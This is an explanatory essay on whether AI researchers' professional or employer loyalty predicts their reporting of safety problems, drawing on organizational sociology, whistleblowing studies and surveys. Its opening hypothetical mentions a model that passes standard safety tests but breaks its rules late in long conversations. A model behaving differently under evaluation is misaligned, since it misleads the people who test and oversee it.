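# Loyalty of AI researchers to their profession and to their employer, and the reporting of safety problems

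## What loyalty to a profession or an employer means, and how it is measured

AI researchers who work for companies belong both to their employer and to the discipline of machine learning, whose members review one another's papers and meet at the same conferences. They usually don't have to choose between the two. The choice comes up when a researcher finds a safety problem in a system that her employer wants to release. Her choice matters to people outside the company because they may have no other way to learn about the problem.

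A researcher at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) might find, ten days before a launch, that the new model follows its safety rules in the company's standard tests but breaks some of them when the same requests come late in a long conversation. Other researchers would expect her to rerun the test, write down the method so that others could repeat it, and report the result whatever it is. Her managers would expect her to tell them quickly, keep the finding confidential, and accept that someone else decides about the launch. For a few days she can do all of this, but the two sets of expectations conflict if her managers hear her out, launch on schedule, and publish a safety report that omits the finding.

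She can then report the problem internally, to a more senior manager, a compliance office, a safety committee or the board, or externally, to a regulator, an outside evaluator, the press or the public. Either can count as whistleblowing, which means that a present or former member of an organization discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. She can also resign, with or without giving her reasons, or she can let the matter drop, which leaves no record to study.

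No known study has directly tested the obvious guess that AI researchers will report a problem if they put their discipline first, but not if they put their company first. Such a test would measure both attachments in AI researchers and then record who reported a problem. The available evidence comes from research on other occupations, surveys that ask AI staff about their views and intentions, and a handful of public disputes. The people who tried to measure "loyalty" meant different things by it, so interpreting their results requires knowing which meaning each used.

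### Cosmopolitans and locals

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner gave the two loyalties their usual names in organizational research, in a two-part article of 1957 and 1958. He had studied a small private liberal arts college and, according to *Manifest & Latent Roles*, a Talking About Organizations podcast page on the article, found that official positions did not explain how people there behaved. Some, the "locals", were loyal to the college, while others, the "cosmopolitans", were more committed to their expertise and to the wider community of people who shared it than to the college. Gouldner called these latent roles because colleagues act on them even though no job description mentions them.

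He saw this as a problem for managers, because a modern organization needs both loyalty and expertise, and he thought locals mostly supply the loyalty while cosmopolitans supply the expertise. This fits a frontier lab reasonably well, since the people best able to find a subtle fault in a model are likely to have a reputation outside the company and other job options.

Glaser (1963) argued that one person can be attached to both a profession and an employer, rather than being one of Gouldner's two kinds of people. He used questionnaires that all 332 resident researchers at a large government medical research organization had answered in 1952. He counted scientists as highly motivated if they rated both the freedom to pursue their own ideas and contributing to basic knowledge as of the "utmost" importance, and 56 percent did. Contrary to what Gouldner's split would predict, these scientists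 did not neglect the organization. They were more likely than the others to put in long hours on their own research, but their total working week was also longer, so the extra research time did not come out of committee work or help for colleagues. More of them reported a strong sense of belonging to the organization, and they were no more likely to be planning to leave.

Glaser explained this by the organization's purpose, which was basic research, so serving it also meant serving science. He thought earlier writers had found two opposed camps because they had studied industrial laboratories, where the company wanted products and the scientists wanted to advance knowledge. He predicted that if such a research organization turned towards applied work, some of its most motivated scientists would become purely cosmopolitan, while others would lose a little of their professional motivation and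 accept the new goals. Glaser acknowledged that he was suggesting these ideas rather than testing them, and that his data were old and his indexes crude. The scientists he studied were also not being asked to report on anyone. His prediction is still worth considering for companies that began by publishing research freely and later came to depend on selling products.

Patterson's *Cosmopolitan-Local* (1971) examined the same question in a larger group, 1,949 full-time faculty at four universities. He wrote five statements to capture the cosmopolitan orientation and five to capture the local one, and scattered them through a long questionnaire. If the two orientations were opposite ends of one scale, people who agreed with one set of statements should have tended to disagree with the other. Factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, sorted the statements into two separate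 groups at all four universities, although a third, mixed group also appeared at two of them. Patterson concluded that a person can be high on both orientations, low on both, or high on only one.

For the researcher with the faulty model, this means that the question of which loyalty is stronger may have no useful answer until the two conflict. She may have felt equally devoted to her field and her company for years. It also means that a survey has to ask about each attachment separately, because a question that makes people choose between them will divide them into two groups even if no such groups exist.

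### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when something they are attached to disappoints them. They can remain members and complain in the hope of improving matters, which he called voice, or they can leave, which he called exit. He built his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* on this distinction and returned to it in *Exit, Voice, and the State*.

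Complaining conveys more information than leaving. Lowenstein (2025), writing about the book in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the example of a restaurant customer. If the customer tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked, the message is clear, even if she ignores it. If the customer stops coming, the owner has to guess why. Similarly, the reason for a resignation from an AI company is unclear unless the person explains it. Leaving also ends the chance to complain from the inside, whereas someone who complains and gets nowhere can still leave.

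In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays people's decision to leave, or "holds exit at bay". He mostly thought this was good, according to the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options, because the organization has time to hear loyal members and change course while they stay. Their complaints carry more weight because they might eventually leave, and they do leave if the organization declines far enough. Hirschman also acknowledged that too much loyalty could turn into complacency about decline.

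Hirschman's theory began with customers, but a manager has a good deal of power over a researcher who complains, whereas a shop has none over a customer. The manager may also take the complaint as a sign of disloyalty, so a loyal employee can conclude that loyalty means keeping quiet. Critics of the book have pointed out that loyalty can lead to silence as easily as to voice, and this is the main reason the theory can't be used to predict whether an attached employee will report more or less. Hirschman's idea of voice is also too broad for the question here. It covers everything from grumbling to open protest, so it includes both a memo to the head of safety and a call to a journalist, even though an employee might think the memo loyal and the call a betrayal.

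### Three kinds of commitment, and the questions that measure them

Psychologists have replaced "loyalty" with "commitment". Organizational commitment is attachment to one's present employer. John Meyer and Natalie Allen proposed in 1991 that it comes in three kinds. A person with affective commitment stays because she wants to, one with normative commitment because she feels she ought to, and one with continuance commitment because she would lose too much by leaving. In 1993 Meyer, Allen and Smith applied the same three kinds to occupations. In a study of student and registered nurses, they found that they could distinguish the three kinds of occupational commitment from one another and from the three kinds of organizational commitment.

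Respondents rate how much they agree with 24 statements about their employer and 18 about their occupation. The sample statements below come from two research summaries published by the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), *Organizational Commitment* and *Occupational Commitment*.

| Kind | Sample statement about the employer | Sample statement about the occupation |
|---|---|---|
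| Affective | "This organization has a great deal of personal meaning for me" | "I am proud to be in the (occupation) profession" |
| Normative | It would not feel right to leave, even for a better job elsewhere | "I am in (occupation) because of a sense of loyalty to it" |
| Continuance | "I feel that I have too few options to consider leaving this organization" | "Changing professions now would be too difficult for me to do" |

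Only the first two rows, affective and normative commitment, sound like loyalty in the everyday sense. The third, continuance commitment, is closer to being stuck. According to QIC-WD, affective and normative commitment are both linked to more of what psychologists call "citizenship behaviour", useful things a job doesn't require, such as helping colleagues and suggesting improvements, but continuance commitment is not.

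The sample statement for continuance would also be a poor measure for many AI researchers. They have plenty of options, but may stay because their shares in the company vest, or become theirs, only if they remain for a set time. *Extension of the Three-Component Model of Commitment to Five Foci*, which tested the scales on 478 university alumni and 186 hospital nurses, found that "high sacrifice" and "low alternatives" were distinguishable parts of continuance commitment to an employer. A researcher with four job offers and a large unvested grant would score high on the first and low on the second, and a scale that averaged the two would give her a middling score.

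QIC-WD reports that commitment to an occupation and commitment to an employer are strongly correlated across many occupations. Commitment to the occupation is also higher where the employer's standards and goals match those of the occupation, as they might for a lawyer in a law firm but might not for one in a chemical company. Glaser made the same argument about congruent goals with less data. The data are correlations, so they cannot show which causes which. Researchers who measured only one of the two commitments could easily attribute to it an effect of the other.

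### Is machine learning a profession?

Much of the evidence on professional commitment comes from nurses, accountants, engineers and others in occupations with formal institutions. How far it applies to AI researchers depends on what kind of occupation AI research is.

IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, which is about compliance and governance staff, lists what a profession needs: specialist knowledge, a common vocabulary, training, certification and a community of practitioners. Machine learning researchers have most of this. They have large conferences and peer review, and they keep their reputations when they change companies. They also have codes of ethics, including one from the Association for Computing Machinery, a learned society for the whole of computing, and one from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. But they do not need a licence from a professional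 body to train a model, and no such body can bar them from the field for training one recklessly or for keeping quiet about what it does. They could continue working even if a learned society expelled them.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), a law review article, proposes turning AI engineering into a profession modelled on medicine. Its stated purpose is to move control over system design from companies to engineers. An earlier article on the law site Lawfare, written after OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, presented professionalization as the option missing from the American debate, arguing that companies would sacrifice safety whenever it meant giving up a competitive advantage. *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (Oldfield, 2023) describes practitioners who faced so many competing standards that they did not know which to rely on. It proposes a milder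 measure, a training and accreditation programme, as a partial remedy.

Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* sets out objections to licensing that are familiar from other licensed trades. The field may be too young, and licensing may discourage innovation. Licensing boards have a record of protecting their members' incomes, as when doctors keep nurse practitioners from prescribing. Boards made up only of people in the profession may also fail to discipline their colleagues. This last objection is the most serious for safety reporting, because a board of leading AI researchers would probably draw many of its members from the few companies whose conduct it would judge.

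Machine learning has a strong community but weak institutions. Its researchers can still be cosmopolitans in Gouldner's sense, which requires only that they care about the opinion of colleagues elsewhere. But findings from licensed professions do not carry over to them unchanged. An accountant who stays silent about fraud may risk her licence, which gives her a reason to report it however she feels about accountancy. An AI researcher has no licence to lose, so her profession influences her only through her own feelings about it and what her peers would think if they found out she had stayed silent.

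### Loyalties that look like professional loyalty

If the researcher goes to the press, she may not be putting her profession before her employer, even though commentators will be tempted to say that she is.

A researcher who reports a safety problem with a launch may be acting out of loyalty to the company's stated mission. Several frontier labs tell recruits that they exist to make advanced AI go well for humanity, and an employee who believed this may feel that the launch betrayed that mission. Gouldner divided "locals", employees loyal mainly to their organization, into four types. His "dedicated" locals care about the integrity of the organization's values, while his "true bureaucrats" care about its security. On this reading, a whistleblower motivated by the mission is a local, because she is holding the company to its own promises and need not be appealing to the standards of machine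 learning as a discipline.

Or she may have acted for her colleagues, perhaps because a teammate had raised the same fault and lost influence for it. The study of nurses and alumni measured commitment to the supervisor and to the work group separately from commitment to the organization and the occupation, and the data supported the three-part scheme for each. A person can be devoted to her team but indifferent to the company, and that devotion can also keep her quiet if reporting a problem would end a project her friends have worked on for a year.

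Loyalty to the AI safety community is the attachment most easily mistaken for professional loyalty. This community is a loose network of people in companies, universities and non-profits who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with machine learning but has its own meeting places, funders and heroes, and its norms can conflict with those of machine learning. Machine learning researchers generally think that good results should be published, while some safety researchers think that certain results should stay private because they would help others build dangerous systems. Someone who withholds a paper for that reason is a good member of the safety community but a poor cosmopolitan by the standards of machine learning. There is no established scale for commitment to the safety community or to a lab's mission, so a survey that offers only "profession" and "employer"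 will misclassify people with these commitments.

### How each measure can mislead

Researchers have three ways to measure a person's loyalty to a profession or an employer: survey scales, job moves, and professional identity, meaning the group the person sees herself as part of.

The scales are the most developed measure, but psychologists built them largely to explain why people stay in a job, and people who stay may still speak up. According to QIC-WD, affective commitment to an employer is strongly associated with lower intentions to quit but only modestly with lower rates of quitting. If intentions and behavior differ that much for something as common as changing jobs, the gap should be at least as wide for reporting a safety problem, which most people never do and which can end their career. When a company surveys its own staff, employees may also doubt that their answers are anonymous.

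Job moves are actual behavior and are easy to count. But as with Hirschman's silent customer, a move does not reveal its reason. A researcher may leave for money, for more computing power, or because her manager left. Frequent moves do not always indicate weak attachment to employers. *Knowledge Nomads* describes highly mobile knowledge workers who expect to move on but are strongly committed to each organization while they are there. Staying is also ambiguous, because the data do not distinguish a devoted employee from one who is waiting for her shares to vest.

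Identity is closer to what Gouldner meant. LibreTexts' *Identity and the Organization Member* gives Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael's standard definition of organizational identification, a perception of oneness with a group. One can measure it by asking people about it, or by looking at how they introduce themselves and whose approval they seek. But employers help shape it. *Social identity and the problem of loyalty in knowledge-intensive companies* (2000) treats identification as a central concern for managers in businesses that can be drastically damaged when a few experts leave. Critical scholars have worried that managers use it to keep control. A researcher who calls herself "a safety person at" some company names two groups, and one can't tell from that description which she would side with.

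### Four predictions

The theories support at least four different expectations about who reports.

1. Professional commitment raises reporting. A researcher who takes her standards from the discipline has grounds for objecting that do not depend on her manager's agreement, and her standing elsewhere makes retaliation (punishment for reporting, from dismissal to lost influence) easier to survive.

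2. Organizational commitment suppresses reporting. An attached employee does not want to hurt the company, gives its leaders the benefit of the doubt, and knows that they may see a complaint as disloyal.

3. Organizational commitment raises internal reporting and lowers external reporting. This is Hirschman's loyal member, who stays and argues because she wants the place to improve, and who will not take the argument outside.

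4. Neither commitment matters much once one knows what reporting would cost, whether a trusted channel exists, and how serious the problem is. Put almost anyone in front of a grave danger with a safe way to report it, and she will report it; take the safe way away and most people will not, whatever they feel about their field or their firm.

The first can be true alongside either the second or the third. The second and third are hard to tell apart because the public sees external reports but hardly ever sees internal ones. Loyal employees who constantly raise problems inside a company but never outside it look the same to the public as employees whom loyalty has silenced. Only evidence from inside companies can distinguish the two.

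The fourth prediction is hard to separate from the second because unvested shares fit both. A researcher who may be dismissed for speaking out risks losing her shares, but on Meyer and Allen's scales the shares are also a source of commitment to her employer. If she stays silent to protect them, her silence would count as evidence for the second prediction in one study and for the fourth in another. Any test therefore has to measure affection and obligation separately from financial motives before comparing them.

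## What studies of accountants, engineers and other professions found

*Professional and Organizational Commitment* (Wallace, 1993), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 11 published studies into one estimate, found that employees who were more committed to their profession also tended to be more committed to their employer. If Gouldner was right that locals and cosmopolitans are different people, the opposite should be true. In a later survey of 545 research scientists in Malaysia, whose work is closer to that of AI researchers, those who were more committed to their profession also felt more affection for their employer (a coefficient of 0.43) and more obligation towards it (0.52). The link with continuance commitment, which means staying because of what they would lose by leaving, was much weaker (0.15).

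A researcher with strong professional standards will usually also be fairly loyal to their employer, so a study of who reports safety problems needs to measure loyalty to both the profession and the employer.

### What a correlation means for reporting

Most of the findings are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Suppose 200 researchers each find a serious fault and half of them report it. If commitment to their profession is unrelated to reporting, 50 of the 100 more committed researchers will report, as will 50 of the 100 less committed. If the correlation is 0.2, 60 of the more committed will report and 40 of the less committed. Each group's reporting rate differs from 50 percent by half the correlation, which here is 10 percentage points.

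Someone who knew only which group a researcher belonged to could then guess what she did and be right 60 times in 100, instead of 50. That difference might matter to a company deciding how to train a thousand employees, but it is of very little use in predicting what any one of them would do.

If only 10 percent of people report, the same correlation of 0.2 means that 16 percent report in one group and 4 percent in the other. The gap is smaller than when reporting is common, but the first group is four times as likely to report. Rates that low do occur. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, cite an experiment in which 9.4 percent of people reported when they had the chance.

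### What people say they would do

Researchers who study whistleblowing mostly ask people what they would do in an imagined case, because real whistleblowers are hard to find and companies are reluctant to help. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to see whether the same characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predict both stated intentions and actual reports. All three kinds of characteristics correlated more strongly with what people said they would do than with what people had done.

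They also expected employees who were more committed to their organization to report more, in both imagined and real cases, but they found no significant relationship, according to Taylor and Curtis (2007) in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*. Sims and Keenan (1998) also found no link between organizational commitment and external reporting.

These results count against the simple idea that loyalty to an employer keeps people from reporting problems, but they do not rule out an effect. If loyal employees report more inside the organization and less outside it, the two tendencies could cancel out in a study that counts all reports together.

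The correlations with intentions are probably stronger partly because people answer questions about their values and their imagined conduct in the same sitting. Someone who has just described herself as principled will probably say that she would report, and she risks nothing by saying so. Whether she actually reports also depends on things that have little to do with her values, such as whether she would have to report her own manager.

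Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia about both actual and hypothetical reporting. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5. Oelrich scored an actual report as 5 and a failure to report as 1. Employees who had suspected a crime averaged 2.70, which means that about 42.5 percent had reported it. Those who imagined a case averaged 3.35.

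In both groups, people who feared retaliation more were less likely to report. But the coefficient for fear was four times as large in the real cases as in the imagined ones (−0.32 against −0.08). Oelrich concluded that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. The larger coefficient in real cases seems to contradict the 2005 meta-analysis, which found weaker relationships there.

Some of the difference Oelrich found may come from the scoring. People with a real case could score only 1 or 5, while the others could also choose scores in between, and more spread-out scores tend to produce larger coefficients. Oelrich also ran models suited to yes-or-no answers, in which the coefficient for real cases was −0.40. When he converted the imagined answers to yes or no and dropped only the undecided people, their coefficient was −0.10, still significantly smaller. When he kept only people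 who had answered "very likely" or "very unlikely", it was −0.35, which was not significantly different from the coefficient for real cases. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the analysis treats people who gave less definite answers. A weakness of the 2005 comparison is that its intention and action figures came from different studies with different designs.

The two studies don't show whether imagined cases exaggerate or understate a given factor's influence. Oelrich advises trusting intention studies about which factors matter but being cautious about how much. He did not ask about commitment to a profession or an employer, so his survey can't show whether the influence of either in imagined cases holds in real ones.

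### Auditors who catch their own supervisors

Taylor and Curtis came closest to testing the two loyalties side by side. They gave three short stories to senior auditors at an international accounting firm, and 120 completed the exercise. In each story, a supervisor breaks the profession's code of conduct. One supervisor tells the auditor to sign off an unfinished procedure. Another mentions a job offer from the client and then personally does checks that a junior would normally do. The third is driving a car from the stock of the dealership the firm is auditing, and discourages the auditor from repeating some of the previous year's checks.

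The auditors rated how likely they would be to report each supervisor to others in the firm, how far up they would take the matter, and whether they would support a colleague who reported it. They also answered questions about their identity as auditors, such as whether they felt "a responsibility to uphold the standards of public accounting", and three questions about whether they put the firm before the people they worked with. They then rated how serious each violation was and how responsible they felt for reporting it, and Taylor and Curtis combined these two ratings into one measure.

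| Correlation with | Likelihood of reporting | How far up they would take it | Support for a colleague who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness and felt responsibility | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Identity as an auditor | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Putting the firm before colleagues | 0.26 | 0.27 | about 0 |

If reporting were a yes-or-no choice and half the auditors reported, a correlation of 0.37 would mean that about 68 percent of those with a strong professional identity reported, compared with 32 percent of the rest. This is a large difference by the standards of this research. But for seriousness and responsibility, the correlation would mean a split of 82 and 18 percent, so the auditors' view of the violation was more strongly correlated with their answers than either loyalty was.

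The two loyalties seemed to matter at different stages. When Taylor and Curtis analysed all three influences together, professional identity predicted only whether the auditors would report, and commitment to the firm over colleagues predicted only how far they would take it. The published article, *An examination of the layers of workplace influences in ethical judgments* (2010), has the same pattern. An auditor may report a problem because she identifies with her profession, and keep going after a manager ignores her because she cares about the firm.

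The evidence for the second half of this is thin, because the link between commitment to the firm and persistence only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a more lenient one-tailed test. The appendix to the 2007 paper also lists "strongly agree" as 1 on the identity scale, so a high total would mean a weak identity unless Taylor and Curtis reversed the scores before calculating the correlations. They describe a stronger identity as going with more reporting, and the table above follows their description.

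More importantly for this question, the study never made auditors choose between the firm and the profession, since its commitment questions were about the firm and their colleagues. The supervisors in the stories were harming both the firm and the profession, so an auditor who reported them internally served both. The researcher whose managers leave her finding out of a safety report is in a different position, because the people she would be reporting made the decision on the company's behalf. The auditors' answers do not show what she would do, or whether the auditors would have gone to a regulator if the firm had backed the supervisor.

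### Fairness against loyalty

Psychologists have also studied reporting in terms of moral values, without asking about professions. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argued in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that reporting brings fairness, or treating everyone by the same rules, into conflict with loyalty, or favouring one's own group.

In an initial online study, 83 people said how much they valued fairness and loyalty, and how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. Willingness fell steadily with closeness to the offender, from a stranger to an acquaintance, a friend and a family member.

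To test whether these values cause reporting rather than only correlate with it, Waytz and colleagues tried to change people's values. They had 142 people write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, before answering the same questions. The justice writers averaged 4.98 on the seven-point scale and the loyalty writers 4.47. A repeat with 151 people gave 4.67 and 4.30. As correlations, these differences would be roughly 0.23 and 0.18. The essays made no clear difference to people's willingness to report strangers. They had the largest effect on willingness to report friends and family, as one would expect if loyalty holds people back. In a further experiment, the same kind of prompt increased actual reporting in an online marketplace.

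Two of the three measures in the first study forced people to choose between fairness and loyalty, for instance by asking whether they would rather have a fair person or a loyal one as a friend. When Waytz and colleagues looked at separate ratings of the two values, neither predicted reporting on its own. Patterson's study of professors had shown that a person can score high on two loyalties at once, but a forced choice can't identify people who rate both options highly.

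Dungan and colleagues then tested the idea in real workplaces, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 United States federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Dungan and colleagues counted 1,764 of them as whistleblowers because they had told someone who might be able to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist. Another 1,312 had not reported it, and most of the rest had told only friends, family or co-workers.

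Dungan and colleagues found that employees who were more concerned about fair treatment of people outside their organization were more likely to have reported, and those more concerned about being disloyal to it were less likely. Both relationships held when they accounted for other features of the job and the organization. Of these studies, this one best supports the prediction that loyalty to an employer suppresses reporting, because it covers real decisions by thousands of people.

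One weakness is that the employees answered the questions about loyalty after they had reported or kept quiet. Someone who said nothing may later explain her silence to herself as loyalty, since that sounds better than fear. Worrying about seeming disloyal is also not quite the same as being committed to an employer, since a devoted civil servant might think it loyal to report waste.

Neither value predicted whether people reported inside the organization or outside it. Only features of the organization did, such as whether it had taught its staff how to disclose wrongdoing. This counts against the prediction that loyal employees report problems only inside the organization. However, Dungan and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and Lai that found people who report outside are less committed to their organization, so the question is not settled.

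The federal survey also had a section on professional affiliation, but Dungan and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Those data would have let them compare professional ties with actual reporting in a very large sample.

Dungan and colleagues ran a second survey with 150 people from many occupations and found the same pattern. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, participants knew only that they were taking a workplace survey, so talk of ethics had not primed them. They also predicted the pattern poorly, expecting the organization's rules and procedures to matter much more than they did. Oelrich had found the opposite error, that employees underestimated the effect of practical conditions. He inferred this from how people answered an imagined case, whereas Dungan and colleagues asked people directly what they thought mattered.

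A more basic objection is that the person who reports may be loyal too, but to a larger group. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that a whistleblower often has to weigh one loyalty against another, and that she is more likely to report if she is thinking about the wider group to which she and her colleagues belong. This describes an AI researcher's position better than a choice between fairness and loyalty does, because she belongs to her field, knows others in it and wants their respect. A scale that measures loyalty only as devotion to the employer would count her as disloyal for siding with her field.

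### The BART engineers

The best-known case of engineers in this position began before these surveys. In the early 1970s, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was building a railway around San Francisco with computer-controlled trains. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, came to doubt that the control system was safe or being tested properly. They told their managers, who did not act on their warnings. The engineers then took their concerns to members of BART's board, and the dispute reached the newspapers. The board backed the managers, and BART dismissed all three in March 1972.

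That October, a few weeks after the line opened, a fault in the control system sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont station and injured several people. The engineers had not predicted that fault, but the accident made their general doubts look reasonable.

Two engineering societies took their side. The California Society of Professional Engineers looked into the affair and asked the state legislature to investigate BART. When the engineers sued, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main international society for their field, filed a brief in support. The IEEE argued that an engineer's contract implicitly includes a duty to protect the public, so an employer who dismisses her for fulfilling it breaks the contract. The engineers settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the argument. In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award for service in the public interest.

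The engineers started with their managers and went up to the board, as loyal members do in Hirschman's account. Professional bodies supported the standards they were defending, but the society's petition and the IEEE's brief both came after the dismissals, and neither got the engineers their jobs back. The societies could still tell the public and later employers that the three had behaved as good engineers, which is some help to a person whose former managers are calling her a troublemaker.

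The BART case alone can't show that professional commitment made the engineers speak up. Nobody measured their commitment, and nobody knows how many other engineers at BART had the same doubts and kept them to themselves.

### Thirty people who reported

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected cases like this one to help governments design a reporting office for the AI industry. They drew 30 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields, including the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment afterwards. They left a field blank when the evidence was unclear, so many of their results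 are ranges.

At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Many had other motives too. At least a third bore a grudge, and 27 percent had some financial reason. Only two seemed to have hesitated because a report would harm the organization, and 25 had not. At least 43 percent had feared retaliation, at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act, and at least 47 percent had felt social pressure. Between 57 and 67 percent did suffer retaliation.

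Everyone in the dataset had reported, so it cannot show how many people stayed silent out of loyalty to their employer. The figure for moral motives has the same problem. Perhaps 87 percent of the colleagues who said nothing were just as troubled by what they saw, in which case moral concern would not distinguish the two groups. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and looked for information about silent colleagues where they could, but it was too patchy to publish.

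The dataset is better evidence of what people do once they have started reporting. Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside the organization and half to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. Beri and Baker cite another study, without the same bias towards famous cases, that found the same movement. Internal and external reporters therefore look less like two kinds of people, since many external reporters first reported internally and got no answer. A survey that records only the final step would miss that they began loyally, by reporting inside the organization.

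Only four of the 30 asked for anonymity. The share among whistleblowers in general is almost certainly higher, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to end up on a list of famous ones. Better evidence comes from *Whistleblowing in public accounting* (Curtis and Taylor, 2009), in which 122 auditors said how likely they would be to report under different conditions. They were significantly less willing when the report would disclose their identity. They were about equally willing whether the report was anonymous or the firm promised to protect their identity.

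### What should carry over to AI researchers

The effect of fear and exposure should apply most readily to AI researchers, because it appeared among auditors and among employees in three countries and does not depend on having a licence. It may be stronger at AI companies. Beri and Baker note that whistleblowers there may give up very lucrative careers, and that the industry is small and close-knit, which makes the social consequences of reporting worse. Anonymity is also harder to provide, because a manager who hears about a fault from a regulator may have only a few people to suspect, such as the four who ran the test that found it.

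There is also good reason to expect that AI researchers who are more committed to their field will usually be more committed to their company, as was true of the Malaysian scientists. This may no longer hold when the company's goals change, as Glaser predicted, so a survey taken in a quiet year might not describe the same people during a dispute over a launch.

The link between professional identity and a first report is less likely to be as strong among AI researchers. The auditors were judging violations of a written code that everyone at their firm had studied, and their profession's rules plainly forbid signing off unfinished work. Machine learning has no equally established rule about which test results a safety report must include. A researcher who objects to an omission first has to persuade people that it is a violation, and other good researchers may disagree with her. The seriousness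 of a violation and a sense of responsibility influenced the auditors most, and both are harder to be sure of without an agreed standard.

An AI researcher would also have less support afterwards. The BART engineers had one society willing to petition a legislature and another willing to go to court, and they still lost their jobs. Computing's learned societies could make similar arguments for her, but they have no licensing rules to cite. Her reputation among other researchers may protect her better, because it could get her another job. That will happen only if people elsewhere know what she found, and her employer may have told her to keep it confidential.

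## What machine learning researchers said they would do, and what Google staff did in 2018

Evidence about auditors and civil servants only suggests how AI researchers might behave. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) asked machine learning researchers what they would do if their organization took on military work they opposed. A year before the survey, thousands of Google employees had faced a real decision of this kind over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Comparing the two shows how far people's actions might differ from their stated intentions, though the comparison is loose.

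The survey closed in October 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than those people use today. Few of the respondents could have worked on anything like a current frontier model.

### Who answered

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences in machine learning. One group had published there in 2018, and the other had published there in 2015 and taken part in an earlier survey. In all, 524 people, or 17 percent of those emailed, answered at least some of the questions. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

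Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and they had lower h-indexes, a score based on how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. Conference authors are also a poor sample of company staff who build products and rarely publish. Zhang and colleagues did not think response bias was a serious problem overall, but the sample covers well-known researchers at companies least well, and they matter most to the question of loyalty to an employer.

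### What they said they would do

Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, picked at random, and rated how much they would support or oppose researchers in their country working on each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a use, strongly or somewhat, then said what they would do if their own organization decided to work on it.

| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
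|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

The possible actions ranged from avoiding the project to resigning. Most opponents of each use said they would avoid working on it, raise their concern with a superior involved in the decision, or sign a petition. For lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to fire, 75 percent of opponents said they would avoid the work and 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Of everyone who rated these weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out in the media or online.

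The two ways of counting imply that about 74 percent of respondents opposed work on these weapons, since 42 percent of 74 is 31. About a third of the opponents would therefore have gone public. Because each person saw only two of the three uses, at most about 350 people rated the weapons, and 31 percent of them is roughly 110 people. A sample that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, before allowing for the 83 percent who never replied.

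The answer option "resign or threaten to resign" combines Hirschman's exit and voice. The 31 percent who chose it could be mostly people who would threaten to resign, and the published figures don't separate the two groups.

Fewer people said they would go public than said they would resign or threaten to, even over machines designed to kill. Loyal employees keeping their objections inside the organization could explain this, but so could a dislike of publicity or a belief that a journalist would be no help. Zhang and colleagues did not report a measure of how attached each person was to their employer, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

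### Trust in companies and in scientific bodies

Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents would trust various organizations to act in the public's interest if those organizations could strongly shape advanced AI. Each person rated five randomly chosen organizations from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

Only two kinds of organization averaged above 2: non-governmental scientific associations, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and intergovernmental research organizations, such as the physics laboratory CERN. The European Union averaged 1.98, the Partnership on AI (a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups) 1.89, and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more, and Facebook and three Chinese firms least. Researchers working in the United States gave the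 American military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in a separate survey.

The respondents trusted scientific bodies more than companies, but this doesn't show that they were cosmopolitans, because the question was about organizations in general and not about their own employers. A Google researcher could think a learned society more likely than a company to serve the public and still feel no particular duty to it. She might also trust her own team at Google more than either kind of organization.

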